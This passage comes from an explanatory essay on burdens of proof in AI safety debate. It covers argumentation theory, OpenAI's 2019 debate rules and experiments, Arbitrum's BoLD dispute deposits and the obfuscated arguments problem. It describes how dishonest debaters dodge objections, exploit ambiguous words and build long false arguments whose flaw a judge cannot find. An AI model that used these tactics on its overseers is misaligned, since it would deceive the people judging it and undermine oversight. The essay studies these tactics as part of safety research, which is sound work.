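| A witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Acquittal | Prosecution |
| A second witness convincingly says the accused had time to run away | Conviction | Defence |
| The defence shows that the second witness is a friend of the victim | Acquittal | Prosecution |

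The tactical burden shifts between the parties as new evidence changes who is likely to win. The burden of persuasion does not shift, because the law assigns it to one party and the fact-finder checks only once, after all the evidence is in, whether that party has met it. It still affects how much each reply has to achieve. When self-defence is at issue, for example, the defence only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while the prosecution has to remove it.

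Lawyers have often confused the tactical burden with the burden of production. The evidence scholar John Wigmore wrote that the duty to produce evidence can shift from one party to the other. Prakken and Sartor disagree. They hold that a party that has produced enough evidence has discharged the burden of production for good, and that only the tactical burden then passes to its opponent.

The parties have to guess where the tactical burden lies, because they don't yet know how the fact-finder will compare the arguments. But if an objector questions an assumption and the claimant doesn't support it, the claimant is certain to lose that argument. An objector in an AI debate could therefore pressure the claimant by questioning an assumption in a single sentence.

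### Whether an objector owes reasons for doubting

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who helped create Carneades, recognises two ways of criticising an argument. The objector can ask a question without giving reasons, or can back the question with an argument for the opposite view. A question is enough to challenge an ordinary premise or an assumption, but an objector who raises an exception must also argue for it. Van Laar (2014), in *Motivated Doubts*, argues that Walton's account leaves out a third way, in which the objector explains a doubt without trying to prove the opposite.

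The idea comes from *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011). In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure about the phosphorus, and Bruce asks why she doubts it. Bruce still has to defend his claim, but van Laar and Krabbe don't think he is dodging that duty by asking, since Wilma's answer could tell him what he needs to show. If she knows of another way to test for phosphorus, for instance, he can run that test or explain why it is unnecessary.

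They call the duty to answer such requests the burden of criticism, and it varies with what the objector has said:

- An objector who questions something the parties had agreed on, or something that counts as common knowledge in their field, must explain the doubt if asked. The claimant can also demand an argument that it is appropriate to reopen the point.
- If the point was never common ground, the claimant may ask for an explanation but the objector may decline. Giving one is still the better move, because it helps to settle the disagreement.
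- An objector who says that a claim is false, instead of merely doubting it, must argue for that if asked.

The best argument for allowing bare questions is that a doubt isn't a claim. Someone who asks whether the engineer had evidence hasn't said that she had none, so they have nothing to prove. Van Laar and Krabbe accept this, so they ask objectors to explain their doubts, not prove them. For exceptions, Walton's side can argue that it is difficult to prove an expert has never been unreliable. Van Laar replies that explaining a doubt is much less demanding than proving the opposite, so accepting an explanation would encourage objectors to speak up and claimants to address the objectors' worries. For example, an objector could say that, for all the claimant has shown, the engineer works for the firm that built the bridge. In Carneades, this remark would have no effect without evidence that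 she does.

Fabrizio Macagno, commenting on van Laar's work, warns that a claimant who can demand reasons may keep asking for them instead of defending the claim. Marcelo Dascal, in his reply to van Laar and Krabbe, points out that when each side wants to win, helping the opponent defeats the objector's purpose.

Dascal's point applies to the 2018 debate proposal. Because that debate is zero-sum, an AI objector would have no reason to volunteer an explanation, so the rules would have to require one. But a system that writes fluently could explain a baseless doubt almost as easily as a good one. The requirement would therefore be better at narrowing a dispute than at deterring false objections, since it would commit the objector to a particular doubt and the claimant would not have to guess what would satisfy it. Van Laar and Krabbe argue from what a good discussion needs and report no experiments,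 so how much the requirement would narrow disputes in practice is unknown.

### Who classifies the questions, and what the answers cost

For an established scheme, Gordon and colleagues suggest working out what its drafters intended, much as a court interprets a statute. A new step in an AI system's argument has no drafters. If the claimant chose the premise types, it could list its weakest points as exceptions and leave the objector to find evidence against them. If the objector chose them, it could make every premise an assumption and question them all.

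The parties could instead argue about the classification. *Formalising Arguments about the Burden of Persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor, 2007) presents a logic for arguing about who should bear that burden, and Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier dialogue game that also allowed such arguments. In a recursive debate, this would add a second dispute. To settle it, the judge would have to decide which system has better access to the evidence, which she may find as hard as the original question.

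The model also doesn't account for the work of answering. Suppose the claimant meets every question about an expert by citing another expert. Each new argument brings two new assumptions, credibility and evidence, which the objector can question in turn. After five rounds the claimant has had to give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 answers, while the objector has needed only one sentence per question. Carneades can calculate whether the original claim still stands at any point, but it has no rule that ends the questioning or penalizes the objector if all 62 answers are good.

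## OpenAI's 2019 rules: concede an objection or stake the debate on it

A claimant who has to answer every question will eventually run out of time, even if every answer is good. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI worked out debate rules that prevent this. A debater may concede an objection or contest it. If the debate turns to a contested objection, whoever loses on that objection loses the whole debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these rules and the experiments with people that led to them.

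### Physics debates between people

The team used people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

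The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but the debaters could reliably answer and explain. One question was about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because a small statistical improvement would not have shown that honesty had a clear advantage. They also accepted that success with human debaters might not carry over to AI systems that argue better than any person.

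In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to have crowd workers judge the transcripts, but the workers tended to rush. The debates were still unreliable when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

Dishonest debaters were too good at avoiding the weak parts of their arguments. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were uneven in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges also lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

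Dishonest debaters who explained the problem first had another advantage. They could break it down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework. The honest debater then had to attack that argument instead of presenting a better one. The team therefore wanted both debaters to present an argument and attack the other's, and to do so at the same time.

### The rules in order

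Each round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. A depth limit caps the number of remaining rounds.

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
2. Both then object to the other's argument. They can make any number of objections, to particular claims or to the way the argument fits together, but the objections can have at most 250 characters in total.
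3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or contests every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are contested objections, the debate turns to one of them. A new round begins on that claim and objection, with the depth limit reduced by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. If both sides have conceded every objection, or the depth limit is zero, the judge decides. The judge may read earlier rounds for context but should concentrate on the last one, and asks whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

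These rules impose almost no burden of production. "(2) is false" is only 12 characters long, so a debater has room to deny all four of the opponent's supporting claims several times over. The length limit restricts how well a debater can explain each objection much more than how many they can raise. A fuller defence has to wait until the debate turns to that objection.

The debate pursues only one objection from each round, however many a debater raises. A depth limit of five allows at most six rounds, so neither side has to write more than 24 supporting claims. This stops a dishonest debater from winning by exhausting the other side.

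The judge's question seems to put the burden of persuasion on the objector. Read literally, it means the objector loses a tie, because an objection that makes the claim no better has not made it more accurate. But Barnes and colleagues also say the judge simply decides which side is better, and they give no rule for a judge who can't tell.

### Why the dishonest debater chose the objection

The team had not yet settled how to choose among contested objections, so it made the conservative assumption that the dishonest debater chooses. If the honest debater wins even then, it should also win under a fairer method.

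This means a single weak objection can lower the honest debater's chance of winning. Suppose there are three contested objections, and the honest debater would win on them 95, 90 and 60 per cent of the time. If the deciding objection were chosen at random, the honest debater would win about 82 per cent of the time. If the dishonest debater knows these odds and chooses the objection, the honest debater wins only 60 per cent of the time. An honest debater therefore has a reason to leave out doubtful objections and to concede doubtful ones from the other side.

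In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski raised the further problem that the rules don't force a dishonest debater to say where the honest argument goes wrong. In his example, the honest debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4 by splitting the sum into smaller ones. The opponent ignores this and says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and the answer must be one less. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can appeal to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Anyone can see that these sums are wrong, but on a harder subject the debate could reach its depth limit before the error became obvious.

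Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested in reply exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. That would prevent a dishonest debater from keeping the discussion away from the honest argument, but it would not shorten a false argument that is too long for the depth limit.

### Counting primes to the end

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

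| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

The numbers from 11 to 20 contain four primes, so a total of nine requires five primes among the numbers up to 10. Conceding the objection would reduce the total to eight and give up the original claim. The dishonest debater therefore contests it, and the debate moves to a second round about the numbers up to 10.

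The dishonest debater can now exploit the ambiguity of "between." There are three primes up to 5, so the debater needs two more between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the argument has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime. A debater who never has to define the word can use whichever meaning answers the current objection.

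The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the answer is "greater than 5 and no greater than 10." That makes the claim of two primes false, so the honest debater objects and the debate moves to a third round. If the range had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to the total.

Neither side has an objection left to contest in the third round, so the judge decides. Only 7 is prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the objection is right and the dishonest debater loses the whole debate.

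Letting the dishonest debater choose the objection does little harm here, because the honest debater can win on any objection worth contesting. Physics questions were harder. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and the two halves of the argument relied on different meanings. Pointing out this ambiguity in 250 characters did not work reliably.

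The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from when it made an earlier statement, before it knew where the debate would go. The debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. The opponent must either commit to a meaning by answering consistently or risk being caught in a contradiction. In the idealised mathematical version, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

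People can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier round. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figure for the full set of rules. They were still finding failures easily in their own tests. In 2020 Barnes looked for outside volunteers to try to break the team's protocol, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins.

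### What a contested objection costs

A debater who is already losing risks little by staking the whole debate on one objection. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning, who has an incentive to make any objection with a better chance of success than that.

The honest debater can limit the damage from an objection by conceding it. It should contest the objection only if doing so gives it a better chance of winning the debate than conceding would. The table shows four possible objections by a dishonest debater who has a 10 per cent chance of winning before objecting. It assumes that the debate turns to any objection the honest debater contests, and that both sides know the odds.

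| Dishonest debater's chance if the objection is contested | Chance if it is conceded | Honest debater's best reply | Dishonest debater's new chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | Contest | 5% |
| 15% | 12% | Concede | 12% |
| 15% | 30% | Contest | 15% |
| 40% | 11% | Concede | 11% |

In the second row, the honest debater would win on the objection 85 per cent of the time, so the objection is probably wrong. Conceding it is still better, because that leaves an 88 per cent chance of winning. In the third row, the odds on the objection are the same, but the honest debater has to contest it because it attacks something the honest argument depends on.

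The dishonest debater gains in three of the four cases. The gains are smaller when the honest debater can concede. If conceding did no harm, the dishonest debater would neither gain nor lose, so nothing would discourage the objection.

The stake matters much more in an even debate. If a debater has a 50 per cent chance of winning and raises an objection with a 15 per cent chance of success, the debater loses 35 percentage points if the opponent contests it. The same objection adds 5 points for a debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning, and 13 points for one with a 2 per cent chance. A debater can't lose more than their remaining chance of winning, so the deterrent disappears as that chance approaches zero. A separate penalty, such as the money deposits used in blockchain disputes, could still deter a debater who has lost hope of winning.

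Staking the debate on an objection can also deter the honest debater from raising a valid one. Suppose the honest debater has a 90 per cent chance of winning and notices a flaw in the other argument. The judge would accept an objection to it 80 per cent of the time. If the opponent contests the objection, raising it reduces the honest debater's chance of winning from 90 to 80 per cent, so the honest debater does better not to mention the flaw.

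A failed plea of self-defence brings no further penalty either, but a judge can keep a baseless one from the jury. The 2019 rules have no such threshold, so only the stake discourages bad objections, and it is least effective on the debaters most likely to make them.

### What silence and concessions tell the judge

When a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the rules tell the judge to assume that the judge would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it. The rules also tell the judge to assume that there are no obvious objections to the remaining claims that the judge would probably have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong, and left finding the correct ones as an open problem.

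The assumption about concessions fails in the second row of the table, where the honest debater concedes an objection that the judge would have accepted only 15 per cent of the time. A judge who follows the instructions will treat that objection as probably valid.

Changing the instructions changes how the debaters behave, which in turn changes what the judge should infer from a concession. Suppose the judge starts treating concessions as admissions, which lowers the honest debater's chance of winning after conceding from 88 to 80 per cent. The honest debater will now contest the objection, because contesting still gives an 85 per cent chance. Concessions become rarer, and those that remain are more likely to concern valid objections. The judge should then treat them as stronger evidence, which gives the debaters another reason to avoid conceding.

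A contested objection is also hard to interpret. Suppose a dishonest debater has an 8 per cent chance of winning after contesting an objection that is almost certainly right, and a 3 per cent chance after conceding it. Contesting is the better choice, so the judge can't assume that someone who contests an objection believes it is wrong.

A claim may go unchallenged because it is true, because the opposing debater has used up the 250 characters, or because that debater is too far ahead to risk an objection with an 80 per cent chance of success. The debater may also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. *Debate update*, the team's follow-up from December 2020, reports that dishonest debaters can often construct such arguments.

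Demski and Shah disagreed about this kind of silence. Shah thought that a debater who builds a separate argument instead of objecting is in effect admitting that the other argument would probably survive, which is a bad sign but not an automatic loss. Demski replied that an honest debater may be unable to say which premise is false because the opponent has hidden the contradiction in a complicated argument. Shah's inference is reasonable for short arguments that both debaters understand, but much weaker for the long arguments that people would most need AI debaters to examine.

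The judge also assumes that exactly one debater is honest, and so treats anything both sides accept as true, much as a Dutch court must accept a fact that the other party doesn't contest. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false, but argue that this doesn't affect the best strategy as long as an honest debater usually beats any dishonest one. It could still make training difficult, because both systems may be dishonest early on, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither a reliable reward for lying less.

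### Demski's proposal to make lies cost more

Demski tried to remove the losing debater's incentive by changing the scores. In his proposal, the judge assesses each reply as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument gains one point, and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes scores zero. The points add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn. The scoring is not zero-sum, because one side loses more than the other gains.

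He chose a penalty of two points because a one-point penalty would leave a small profit in lying. Suppose a defeated debater can give a convincing but false reply, and the opponent will certainly refute it if the debate continues. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends first. The false reply gains one point immediately, so its expected value is:

- with a one-point penalty, 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is always positive;
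- with a two-point penalty, 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative if *p* is below one half.

If the debate has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each turn, the lie gains 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one. Under the larger penalty, a defeated debater would therefore do better to concede. Points already lost don't affect this calculation, so a debater who has lied once has no special reason to keep lying.

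Shah's main reply was that the ordinary zero-sum game already rewards honesty if dishonest replies eventually run out. A losing debater may keep arguing but won't necessarily win, because in a long enough debate the honest side reaches an argument that nobody can convincingly refute and has the last word.

He argued that if dishonest replies never run out, no scoring system based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only stable strategy. Every statement, true or false, would have a convincing reply, so nothing in the game would distinguish an honest debater from a dishonest one.

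He also pointed out that the larger penalty could protect a liar. Suppose the first debater lies and the second knows an honest refutation. The first has a 70 per cent chance of finding a convincing false answer to it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the debate ends before the first can give that answer. Raising the refutation is then worth 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.26 points on average, so the second debater does better to concede and leave the lie unchallenged. With a one-point penalty, raising it would be worth 0.37 points. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, and that the chance of a successful false answer would have to be below 50 per cent in every case.

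Vojtech Kovarik, whose analysis of debate Demski discusses, had already defended zero-sum scoring with an example about objections that are hard to explain. In it, a debater sees a fatal flaw in the opponent's argument. Pointing it out would increase the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but may keep quiet if it means that both sides lose.

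Demski later added a note to his post conceding that he had given little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. Such scoring was supposed to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. That is a danger only if almost any argument has a convincing reply, in which case debate has more serious problems than how it is scored.

Demski kept a more modest hope that, even if convincing lies always exist, AI systems find them harder to discover in training than honest replies. If so, a dishonest debater should run out of replies in practice, and the special scoring would seldom be needed. He still thought a losing debater who keeps arguing could cause trouble, but no longer expected a two-point penalty to prevent it.

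## Deposits for disputes in blockchain systems

Several blockchain systems use deposits to settle disputes about the result of a long computation. The two parties narrow their disagreement down to one instruction, and whoever is wrong forfeits a deposit. Unlike the stake in OpenAI's 2019 rules, a forfeited deposit costs a party that is already losing as much as it would cost anyone else.

### Optimistic rollups

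A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest, thousands of computers repeat every computation, which makes results hard to falsify but computing expensive. A rollup does the computing elsewhere and posts the transactions and results to Ethereum. An optimistic rollup posts results without proof, and Ethereum accepts them unless somebody disputes them within a set period. Anyone can rerun the transactions and challenge a result that doesn't match, so one honest checker is enough to catch an error, as *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out.

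Arbitrum One is an optimistic rollup that held about $3.4 billion of its users' money in October 2024. About once an hour, someone posts an assertion, a claim about the result of the latest transactions. If nobody disputes it for about 6.4 days, it becomes final, and users can then withdraw money that depends on it.

An assertion therefore stands by default, like an assumption in the Carneades model, but an objector can't dispute it just by asking a question. The objector has to post a different result and put down a deposit.

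### Narrowing a dispute to one instruction

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied the underlying problem in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer asks several powerful ones to run a program, and wants to be sure of getting the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If their answers differ, the client finds the first step on which they disagree and checks only that step. Arbitrum's original dispute game, launched in 2020, worked in much the same way, according to *BoLD* (2024) by Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum.

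Suppose Daria posts the result of a computation with 1,024 instructions, and her version has an error at instruction 700. Charlie has run the same computation and knows what the memory should contain after every instruction. He challenges her, and she has to commit to what the memory contains after instruction 512. Her answer matches his, so he disputes the second half. Her answer for instruction 768 doesn't match, so he disputes instructions 513 to 768. After ten halvings, they agree about the memory after instruction 699 and disagree about it after instruction 700. Daria then has to prove that instruction 700 produces what she claimed, and she loses when Ethereum checks that single instruction.

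A dispute on Arbitrum One can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, so 69 halvings are enough to narrow it to one step. Each player also had a chess clock that ran during their turns, and a player whose clock ran out lost. The clock enforced what Prakken and Sartor call the tactical burden, because a player who needed to reply would lose by staying silent.

### How BoLD handles many disputes at once

The original game was vulnerable to people who lost on purpose. An attacker could post one false assertion and place deposits on the correct one from several other accounts. Those accounts would then challenge the false assertion one at a time, each losing as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that ten accounts could cause a delay of roughly 20 challenge periods, each about a week long, for the price of ten deposits. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of a little over ten parties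 take part.

BoLD, the replacement, has run on Arbitrum One since 12 February 2025, Arbitrum's launch notes record, and anyone can take part in it. A dispute proceeds as follows:

1. Someone posts an assertion and a deposit.
2. An objector posts a rival assertion and a deposit. Both sides have to commit to the whole history of the computation as well as its result.
3. The two sides halve their histories until they reach the first block of transactions on which they differ.
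4. They place further deposits and narrow the dispute to a range of instructions within that block, and then to a single instruction.
5. The honest side proves that instruction to Ethereum, which leaves the other side with no reply.

Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim opposes it. An assertion wins once it and the smaller claims beneath it have gone unopposed for long enough.

Committing to the whole history prevents the deliberate losses. A computation has only one correct history, so it can be halved correctly in only one way. The deposit backs that history rather than the person who posted it, so if an honest participant disappears halfway through, or a seemingly honest one was only pretending, anyone else can make the next correct move. Because of the commitment, an objector also can't simply deny the assertion and then change its story, as the uncommitted liar could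 in the 2018 digit experiment.

### Deposits and forfeits

Arbitrum's developers set a different deposit for each level of a dispute. The largest is worth about $9.2 million at the price they used, about $2,560 per ETH (Ethereum's currency).

| Level | What the parties are looking for | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The block on which they differ | 3,600 ETH |
| Big step | The range of instructions within that block | 555 ETH |
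| Small step | The single instruction | 79 ETH |

The top deposit has to make delay expensive. A dispute delays everyone's withdrawals, including those unrelated to the disputed result. If all $3.4 billion could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, an extra week would cost its owners about $3.27 million, so the developers recommended a deposit above $3.7 million.

The losing side forfeits everything it deposited. The honest side gets its deposits back, and the Arbitrum Foundation commits to refunding that side's Ethereum transaction fees. Honest parties who placed deposits at the two lower levels share a bounty of 1 per cent of the forfeited money. The rest goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the system.

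Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that the bounty is small because an attacker can sometimes profit by placing the honest deposits too. If winners received all the forfeited money, someone who controlled both sides could delay every withdrawal and recover nearly the full cost. With a 1 per cent bounty, that person loses 99 per cent of the false deposits.

Returning the lower deposits is difficult because two rival claims about the same block can both support the correct assertion even though one of them is false. The false claim may help the assertion win, in which case the protocol chooses the "right winner" for the "wrong reason", in Alvarez and colleagues' words. The Arbitrum Foundation therefore lets the parties continue a dispute after the correct assertion has won, to establish who should get these deposits back.

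### What an attack costs each side

Alvarez and colleagues measure protection against costly attacks with a resource ratio:

(attacker's fees + attacker's deposits) ÷ (honest side's extra fees + honest side's extra deposits).

"Extra" excludes the cost of posting the correct assertion, which someone has to pay even if nobody attacks. Arbitrum's developers calculate a ratio of 6.46 for Arbitrum One, assuming very high Ethereum fees. One answer in their FAQ gives a ratio of 10 and lower-level deposits totalling 1,110 ETH, but another uses the 555 and 79 ETH in the table.

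The deposits grow towards the top because each false deposit at one level can force the honest side to place another at the level below. To keep the attacker's costs at least ρ times the honest side's, each deposit must be roughly ρ times the one beneath it. With L levels, the top deposit is at least ρᴸ times some basic fee. The developers estimate that a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH to open a challenge.

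Suppose an attacker posts ten false assertions, each going wrong in a different block. The table shows the deposits, excluding fees, if the attacker stops there or posts ten more at each lower level.

| Where the attacker places deposits | Attacker locks up and loses | Honest side locks up and gets back | Attacker's deposits ÷ honest side's extra deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion level only | 36,000 ETH | 9,150 ETH | 6.5 |
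| Assertion and big-step levels | 41,550 ETH | 9,940 ETH | 6.6 |
| All three levels | 42,340 ETH | 9,940 ETH | 6.7 |

In the first row, the honest side deposits 3,600 ETH to back one correct assertion and 555 ETH to answer each of the ten false ones at the big-step level, for a total of 9,150 ETH. The attacker loses 36,000 ETH, of which 360 can go to the honest depositors as a bounty and 35,640 goes to the treasury. If the honest side could otherwise earn 3 to 4 per cent a year, locking up its deposits for two weeks costs it 11 to 14 ETH. The ten disputes run in parallel, so they delay withdrawals no longer than one would.

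The ratio overstates the honest side's advantage in small attacks. Against a single false assertion, the honest side must lock up 3,600 + 555 = 4,155 ETH, which is more than the attacker's 3,600. The attacker still loses its whole deposit, but only if the honest side can raise the money in time. In the ten-assertion attack, if the honest side can't raise the extra 5,550 ETH (about $14 million), a false assertion could be accepted, putting billions of dollars at risk.

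Alvarez and colleagues also describe deposits that rise with every rival assertion. The first assertion requires one unit, the second two, and so on. Even if an attacker makes ten false assertions before anyone makes the correct one, the false ones cost 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units and the correct one costs 11. With 100 false assertions, the figures are 5,050 and 101, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's grows with the size of the attack. They think this is practical for one or two levels of dispute, but not for the three that BoLD uses.

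### Cartesi's tournaments

Another rollup project, Cartesi, reduces the honest side's costs by making rival claims compete in a tournament. In its first design, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), claims meet in pairs and the loser of each pair drops out. The correct claim has to win at most four matches against ten false claims, and at most ten matches against a thousand.

The tournament takes longer because each round must finish before the next begins. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could prolong a tournament with one level of dispute to five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. With two levels, Cartesi's figure rises to 16 weeks, even if the attacker never delays the honest side's messages. They were assessing a competitor and had to fill in some details, but the trade-off between the honest side's costs and the length of the dispute is real.

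Cartesi's newer algorithm, *Dave* (2024), should settle a dispute in two to five challenge periods. The honest side's costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses. The design therefore doesn't need high deposits to keep attackers out, so an honest objector is less likely to need other people's money.

A third approach is to pay the honest side as it wins disputes. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) uses rewards from earlier disputes to fund later ones, so the honest side needs the same starting capital however many challengers appear.

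### When honest objectors can't afford to object

Running a node that watches for false assertions on Arbitrum One costs nothing beyond the computer, but if nobody has yet posted the correct result, an objector needs 3,600 ETH to post it and up to 634 ETH more to finish a single dispute. Locking up the 3,600 ETH costs about 108 to 144 ETH a year at 3 to 4 per cent. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a fee meant to cover this cost. Only one proposer counts as active at a time, so the fee does little for the other people who might need to step in.

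The developers' main response is to let people pool money for deposits. Anyone can set up a pool to back an assertion, and others can rerun the computation before they contribute. Contributors don't have to trust one another, but they have about 6.4 days to raise the money.

Pooling wasn't enough for Arbitrum Nova, a smaller rollup that held about $46 million when the developers proposed BoLD. At $2,560 per ETH, a deposit of 3,600 ETH would have equaled a fifth of that. Lowering the deposit would have made delay attacks cheap, so the developers recommended keeping Nova's list of approved participants. A deposit large enough to deter attackers can also exclude honest objectors, particularly when the system is small.

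### When nobody bothers to check

Making objections cheap does not help if nobody looks for errors. Each checker would prefer to leave that work to someone else, especially when cheating seems unlikely. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Suppose a check costs $1 and finding an error pays $10,000. Checking pays only if at least one result in 10,000 is wrong. Good checkers discourage cheating, so errors become rarer and checking stops being worthwhile. If everyone then stops checking, cheating can succeed. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, which Arbitrum's developers cite, found that without a reward for checking, the only equilibrium has people acting at random, checking some results and skipping others.

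BoLD does not pay people for checking. People with money on Arbitrum One have a reason to protect it, and BoLD's developers say a future version could include "attention challenges" that reward people for showing they have checked.

Truebit, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017 for outsourcing computation from Ethereum, plants errors for checkers to find. The party doing a task prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. On a small random fraction of tasks, it must post the wrong answer and is not penalized for it. Checkers can't tell in advance which tasks these are, and anyone who finds a planted error wins a jackpot.

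The planted errors guarantee a minimum error rate even if everyone is honest. If one task in 1,000 contains a planted error and a check costs $1, a lone checker needs a jackpot of $1,000 to break even. The jackpots then cost an average of $1 per task, roughly the same as the checks, and are paid only to people who checked.

### Why AI debate can't simply copy this

BoLD's deposits are safe for honest parties because an honest party with enough money and time is certain to win. It can rerun the computation, compare every step, and find where the other side went wrong. Ethereum then checks the disputed instruction without error.

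An AI objector usually has no correct history to compare with an argument. It may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw. Even an objector that picked the correct half 99 times out of 100 would get through 69 halvings without a mistake only half the time.

The final judgment may also be wrong, which makes deposits risky for the honest side. Suppose an AI objector knows whether its objection is correct, deposits 100 points in training, and argues before a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the objection is correct, the objector still loses the deposit one time in ten, or 10 points on average. A reward of 1 point, by analogy with BoLD's 1 per cent, is much less than this, so the objector would do better not to object.

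A larger reward could still work if the judge is fairly reliable. To encourage correct objections and discourage false ones, it has to lie within these limits:

| Judge's accuracy | Minimum reward for correct objections to pay | Maximum reward before false objections pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 points | 900 points |
| 70% | 43 points | 233 points |
| 55% | 82 points | 122 points |
| 50% | 100 points | 100 points |

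A bigger deposit raises both limits in proportion, so it can't make up for a judge who is little better than chance. Planted errors are also harder to use in debate than in Truebit, where anyone who reruns the task will notice a wrong answer, whether or not someone planted it. An AI objector might learn to spot planted errors but still miss natural ones.

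## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An objector can be certain that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a long series of claims, nearly all of them true, and neither debater can feasibly find the false one.

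Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument people could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was far too long for anyone to read. The debaters would know which small part to examine. When an argument is obfuscated, neither debater knows this.

### A number that both sides know is not prime

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Showing that it has factors is easy, but finding them is so hard that a widely used encryption system relies on the difficulty.

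If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This calculation rules out 15 as a prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of it, and a computer can run it quickly on a number as long as RSA-2048.

A dishonest claimant says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself, and splits this into two subclaims:

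- it has no such factor below some number X;
- it has no such factor above X.

The claimant picks X so that the two subclaims seem equally likely to be true. The objector has run the test and knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If it always knew which range to dispute, it could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. The claimant doesn't know where the factors are either. The square root of RSA-2048 has about 309 digits, and the smaller factor could be anywhere below it, so narrowing the search to a single number takes about a thousand halvings.

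An honest claimant would argue that RSA-2048 has factors by running a primality test and proving that the test works. A dishonest objector can give the same reply the honest objector gave, that one of the steps is wrong but they can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent who says the proof contains a mistake should be able to point to it. They were more worried about arguments for which nobody can tell the judge how hard a flaw should be to find. They noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

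### How a debater builds one

A debater doesn't need a famous number, or any idea of where the flaw will end up. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that has an even chance of being true, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

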